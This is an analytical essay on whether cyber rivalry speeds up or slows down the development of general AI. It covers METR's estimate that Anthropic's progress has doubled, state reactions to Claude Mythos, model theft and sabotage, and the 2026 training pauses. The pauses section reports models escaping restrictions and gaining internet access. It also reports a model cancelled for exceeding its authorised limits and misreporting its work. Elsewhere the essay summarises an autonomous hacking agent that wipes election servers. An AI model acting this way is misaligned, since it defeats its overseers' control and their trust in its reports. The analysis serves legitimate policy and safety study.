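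In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much AI contributed to its AI research and development. It used a scale from 0 to 5 developed by Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at that level in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI either led or worked closely with people on more than 90% of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5, at which AI also finds the problem and puts the solution into use by itself. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Anthropic was grading its own work, largely from internal messages and documents.

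A larger share of AI-led work doesn't prove that progress is faster, since the AI might be doing the easier tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the speed of progress more directly. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, looking at internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

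Most of the doubling comes from Anthropic's index, which METR estimated has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was only 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could reasonably conclude that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and that the trend had not sped up. Anthropic's unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to believe.

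METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Employees using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

Productivity can rise by a factor of 12 while progress only doubles, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster staff don't create more of it. Anthropic's figures from April allow a rough check. Its staff then reported being about four times as productive with AI, and the company estimated that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or a factor of 40. Suppose progress is proportional to *u*ᵉ, where *u* is the productivity factor. Then 40ᵉ = 2, so *e* is about 0.19. A factor of 4 gives 1.3 times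 the progress, and a factor of 12 gives 1.6. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the figure should be about 1.8. The two are reasonably close, given that one is based on employees' impressions and the other on a guess.

The biggest weakness is that readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that almost all evidence on automated AI research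 depends on what companies choose to release. METR had far better access than most outsiders, but it covered only one company.

Anthropic has had to raise its own estimates of the acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have played it down only for its own or outsiders' benefit. In April it judged that AI was not yet doubling the pace of progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

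If AI research would lead to general AI first, cyber conflict isn't necessary, but it could still change when general AI arrives. It would save less time if research were already moving faster. Suppose general AI is ten years away and training on cyber conflict would make progress 5% faster. General AI would then arrive about six months early. If AI research were moving twice as fast, general AI would be five years away, and the same 5% would save only about three months.

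Conflict would matter more if automated research got stuck for lack of something that cyber training could supply. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck serious enough to stop further progress, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how likely one is.

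## How rivalry in cyberspace speeds up or slows down AI development

The third version of the claim, that conflict speeds up general AI through people's decisions, depends on how people respond when a rival pulls ahead. They might spend more on AI, but they might also steal the rival's model, sabotage its training, or slow their own work because an incident frightened them.

### Reactions to Claude Mythos Preview

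A rival's hacking ability speeds up AI development only if leaders notice it, believe it is real, and respond by approving money or loosening rules. Someone then has to turn the money or looser rules into chips, electricity and staff. The result also has to be a more general model, not just a better hacking tool.

Claude Mythos Preview is probably the best test case so far, because Anthropic publicly announced its hacking ability and then gave access to only a few dozen organisations. People in China noticed quickly, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the country's technology media reacted with slightly grudging respect and that few observers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, reports that by September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, had named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese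 infrastructure.

The most prominent Chinese response came in June from 360 Security Technology. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said that a weapon like Mythos "cannot be held only by others", according to NDTV Profit's *China Has The Answer To Mythos?* (2026). He worried about "one-way transparency", in which American organisations could scan software for flaws and Chinese ones couldn't. Anthropic had shared the model for defensive work, but the worry was still reasonable, since a flaw that an American company finds in its own software may also exist in a Chinese copy.

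However, Zhou announced two security products, not a general model. One looks for vulnerabilities and the other automates defence. He also said that 360 wouldn't simply copy the American approach, which he described as relying on the strongest model, the most computing power and the best chips. He may partly be presenting a constraint as a choice, because US export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. 360 claimed that its tool had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had verified 105 of them, about 3%. Reuters couldn't check either number.

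European officials reacted in a similar way. Investor.bg's *Китай може би вече разработва свой Mythos*, citing Politico, reports that Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI, wanted Europe to build its own AI system for cyber defence so that it wouldn't depend on companies like Anthropic. OpenAI instead offered the European Commission access to its most advanced model. A government that accepts such an offer gets better defences without building its own system, but its payments may help fund the company's next model.

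Some reactions to rivalry could slow AI development. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, told members of parliament that several Chinese companies had stopped updating models they used to publish openly, possibly because they were continuing the work in private. If companies close their models out of fear of rivals, outside researchers can no longer build on them. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop exporting a less powerful version of Mythos. Such an order takes customers away from the developer, but it also gives foreign governments a stronger reason to pay for an alternative.

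The early steps are well documented, at least in China and Europe. There is much less public evidence that Mythos caused any government to fund a larger general-purpose model, and both Zhou and Le Hénanff asked for security systems.

### How the sums compare

Governments spend little on cyber conflict compared with what companies spend on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres, according to a Financial Times count made after the companies' first-quarter results. The table compares this sum with three kinds of US government spending.

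| Government spending | Amount | Companies' $725 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's request for cyberspace activities, fiscal year 2026 | $15.1 billion | 48 |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies, July 2025 | Up to $800 million | About 900 |
| Prizes in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million | About 25,000 |

The comparison is rough. The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million each, and it need not spend the full amount. The companies' $725 billion pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. But most of the Pentagon's cyber money goes to protecting networks and running operations, and little of it would make a general model more capable.

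If a frightening attack led the United States to spend another $15.1 billion a year on computing power for general AI, that would add about 2% to the four companies' total. If progress sped up by the same proportion, and general AI were otherwise ten years away, it would arrive about two and a half months early. The gain would probably be smaller, because each extra dollar tends to buy less progress than the one before.

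Secret budgets are unlikely to make much difference to this. The US government requested roughly $115 billion for all its intelligence programmes in fiscal year 2026, including satellites and staff salaries. The four companies planned to invest more than six times as much. China's spending is harder to estimate, but a secret project on the scale of the American companies' would need data centres and power stations that are difficult to hide.

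### What money leaves out

Governments can also speed up AI without paying for it. They decide where companies may build data centres, how quickly the centres are connected to the grid, and which chips can cross a border. The four companies plan to invest about $2 billion a day. If faster permits let them start every project eight days sooner, the investment brought forward would equal what the Pentagon requested for a year of cyber activities.

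Urgency may affect the pace of AI development even more. A government that believes it's losing could ask a company to skip a safety test, lend it security specialists, or let it train on classified data. Secrecy makes such help hard to measure from outside. It can also slow research, because people with separate clearances can't easily share results and may repeat each other's mistakes.

It's difficult to attribute this kind of help to cyber conflict, however. Politicians also want data centres for jobs, growth and ordinary military uses, so they might have approved the same permits without any hacking. Cyber conflict gives people one more reason to want a race that they already supported. For example, Amuse on X's *Anthropic's 154-Page Warning Is the Best Argument Yet for Beating China*, a partisan newsletter, describes a report by Anthropic on the misuse of Claude, including an espionage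 operation against roughly 50 organisations, and concludes that the United States has to win the AI race. But its argument also relies on software for jamming radar and choosing targets in Taiwan.

### The case for military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that rivalry will push states to field fully autonomous hacking agents as soon as they can, even without proper testing. They give two reasons. States already use the threat of attacks on electricity, fuel and water to coerce each other, and an agent could make that threat stronger. An agent could also act as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed the state's leaders or cut off its networks. This might appeal especially to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons.

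Dubber and Lazar divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final act of theft or destruction, and find that existing AI tools can handle the first six with little or no help. The tools are weakest at the last stage, where the agent has to decide by itself what to do in a messy real network. Their proposed agent combines modules for tasks such as writing malware and deceiving staff with an "operations module" that plans and coordinates. In one example, an agent told to disrupt an election learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and backups the day before the printing.

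The paper makes a fairly strong argument that rivalry will bring autonomous attackers sooner. It gives weaker support to the same claim about general AI, since its main point is that such attackers don't need general AI. The paper predicts that they will arrive long before superintelligent AI, because combining existing tools is a much easier problem. It also describes offensive cyber capabilities as comparatively cheap. If a small state can build a useful agent from available parts, it has little reason to pay for a giant training run.

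The operations module may be an exception, because a military that wanted the best planner might pay for a better general model. But Dubber and Lazar expect progress on this module partly because AI systems in general are getting better at long tasks. A military could get much of the benefit by waiting for the next commercial model.

The evidence about what states intend is also limited. In 2025, the authors knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent. They think a ban is unlikely to work because inspectors would have trouble verifying compliance and leaked code spreads easily. They want governments to invest in defensive AI and in backups that don't depend on computers. Such backups would reduce the harm from an attack without making AI more capable.

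### Races towards general AI

States might also race for general AI itself, partly to gain an advantage in cyberspace. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) collects five papers, commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND, on how such a race would affect the risk of war. Two of the papers disagree about whether going faster would be dangerous.

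The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from the period before general AI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She draws on the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. AI makes this worse because outsiders can't inspect data and code as easily as they can count missiles. The Chinese reaction to Mythos fits her account well, since Zhou saw a threat in a programme that Anthropic presented as defensive. Kreps concludes that a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow and secretive one, and that general AI could help leaders predict how a crisis might escalate.

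Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is a large part of the danger because it gives companies an incentive to cut corners. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their 2025 safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. External testing had shrunk from months to days or weeks, although he accepts that more mature safety processes explain some of the change. He also thinks competition will put armed forces at too great a disadvantage if they are more cautious than their rivals.

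Brundage's account better supports the claim about general AI because it describes how rivalry could shorten development, but his examples come mainly from companies competing for customers. Kreps recommends speed as a way to reduce misunderstandings, but that recommendation doesn't show that cyber conflict will produce speed.

The two also disagree about timing, which affects premise 4. Kreps assumed that full general AI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If a government takes two years after a scare to get new data centres working, money approved after Mythos would come too late to matter on Brundage's timetable but would have more than a decade to take effect on Kreps's.

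In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they think a technology can do, even if they're wrong. A government that overestimated what general AI would add to its hacking could therefore spend heavily on the technology and bring it closer without gaining any military benefit.

### Stealing models

A state that falls behind can also try to steal the leader's model. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters fills one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. A thief could spread the copying over weeks to avoid attention. Dubber and Lazar list four incidents in which attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time. Brundage cites RAND's finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers.

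Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post of 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. According to Amuse on X, three US government agencies had warned earlier that month that Chinese companies were extracting American AI capabilities on an industrial scale.

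Theft mainly changes who has a capability. Suppose company A is eight months ahead of company B, and B steals its best model. B gains eight months, but A's next model doesn't arrive any sooner, so neither does the world's first general AI. It would arrive sooner if B contributed ideas or computing power that A lacked, or if A worked faster because it had lost its lead. Theft could also delay it if A became less willing to pay for leads it couldn't keep, or moved some of its researchers to security. B would still need chips to run and adapt the stolen model, and Brundage expects chips to be B's main limit.

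### Sabotaging a rival's project

Rivals could also damage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run, and might eventually bomb the data centres. If every leading state expected this, none would have much reason to make such a bid.

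A cyberattack that crashes a training run might cause little delay. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. If they do this daily, they lose at most about a day of training, plus the time for repairs. Quietly corrupting the training data could cause a much longer delay. If the developer noticed only after three months, it might have to discard three months of work. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

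The proposal also works only if each side knows how close the other is, and Kreps thinks they don't. A state that strikes too early starts a conflict over a project that might have failed anyway, but if it waits too long, the rival may already have what it wanted. Mueller points out that victims may struggle to identify who carried out a covert attack, which weakens any threat of retaliation. He also discusses gentler alternatives, such as hardening facilities or offering to share technology.

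Sabotage would slow the targeted project, but preparing for it could speed up AI for hacking. Each state would want agents to break into its rival's data centres and agents to guard its own. No developer seems to have confirmed publicly that a state has sabotaged one of its large training runs, so the size of either effect is a guess.

### The pauses of 2026

The clearest evidence of slowing comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both paused work in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems or escaped restrictions. No enemy caused these pauses, but they are relevant because people slowed AI development in response to what automated attackers could do.

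| Company | Period | What it paused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several weeks, from July | External cyber tests and its riskier reinforcement learning environments |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and other use of tools by its most capable models |

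OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, tests and other research continued.

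In a briefing about the August measures, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of an urgent need to "prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that expects others to build similar systems has a reason to secure its own, but also a reason not to stay paused for long.

OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training began after a model in training gained internet access and reached an outside chatbot. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes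 training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool.

This contest between attacking agents and a company's defences used a great deal of computing power that OpenAI could have spent on research, but finding and fixing the flaws also let training resume. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

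OpenAI also gave up a release. Gangwar reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026) that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back in late September because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits or communicate well enough about the work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared.

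### How much time the pauses cost

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. AISI calculated from METR's results that the length of software tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.2 months, or about 128 days. If all progress at OpenAI had stopped during the pauses, the tasks its models can handle would be shorter by a factor of 2^(25/128), or about 1.15, at any later date. A model that would have managed 20-hour tasks would instead manage tasks of about 17.5 hours. This is an upper limit, and the true loss was probably smaller because much of the research continued.

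The permanent safeguards may delay development more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. If this applied to all of the company's computing, and its computing power doubled every year, the overhead would set it back by about three months (log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26 years). Monitoring doesn't cover all of that computing, so three months is an upper limit. Staff must also normally pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious security alert within 30 minutes, so false alarms will cause further delays. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, says that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI has some interest in appearing careful, but the claim is consistent with the delays it has had.

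Even so, the pace stayed very fast. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, despite a training pause and a cancelled release in between. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. GPT-6 Astra had scored about the same, but Sol cost $1.01 per task instead of $6.24.

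OpenAI's competitors also kept releasing models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the same index at 65, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. A company that slows down may lose its lead without much delaying the first general AI, because another company can build it instead. The upper limits for OpenAI are therefore larger than the likely effect on the whole industry.

The new safeguards also have to keep up with models that may speed up AI research. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI lost at most 25 days to its two training pauses, whereas a year at double speed produces an extra year of progress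 at the old rate.

A worse incident could have a much larger effect, especially if governments stopped every leading developer at once. A six-month halt across the industry would delay general AI by about as much as anything in the spending comparison could plausibly speed it up, and probably by more. But governments would have to agree on the halt and enforce it against rivals who feared falling behind, and a serious cyberattack by one of those rivals would make agreement harder.
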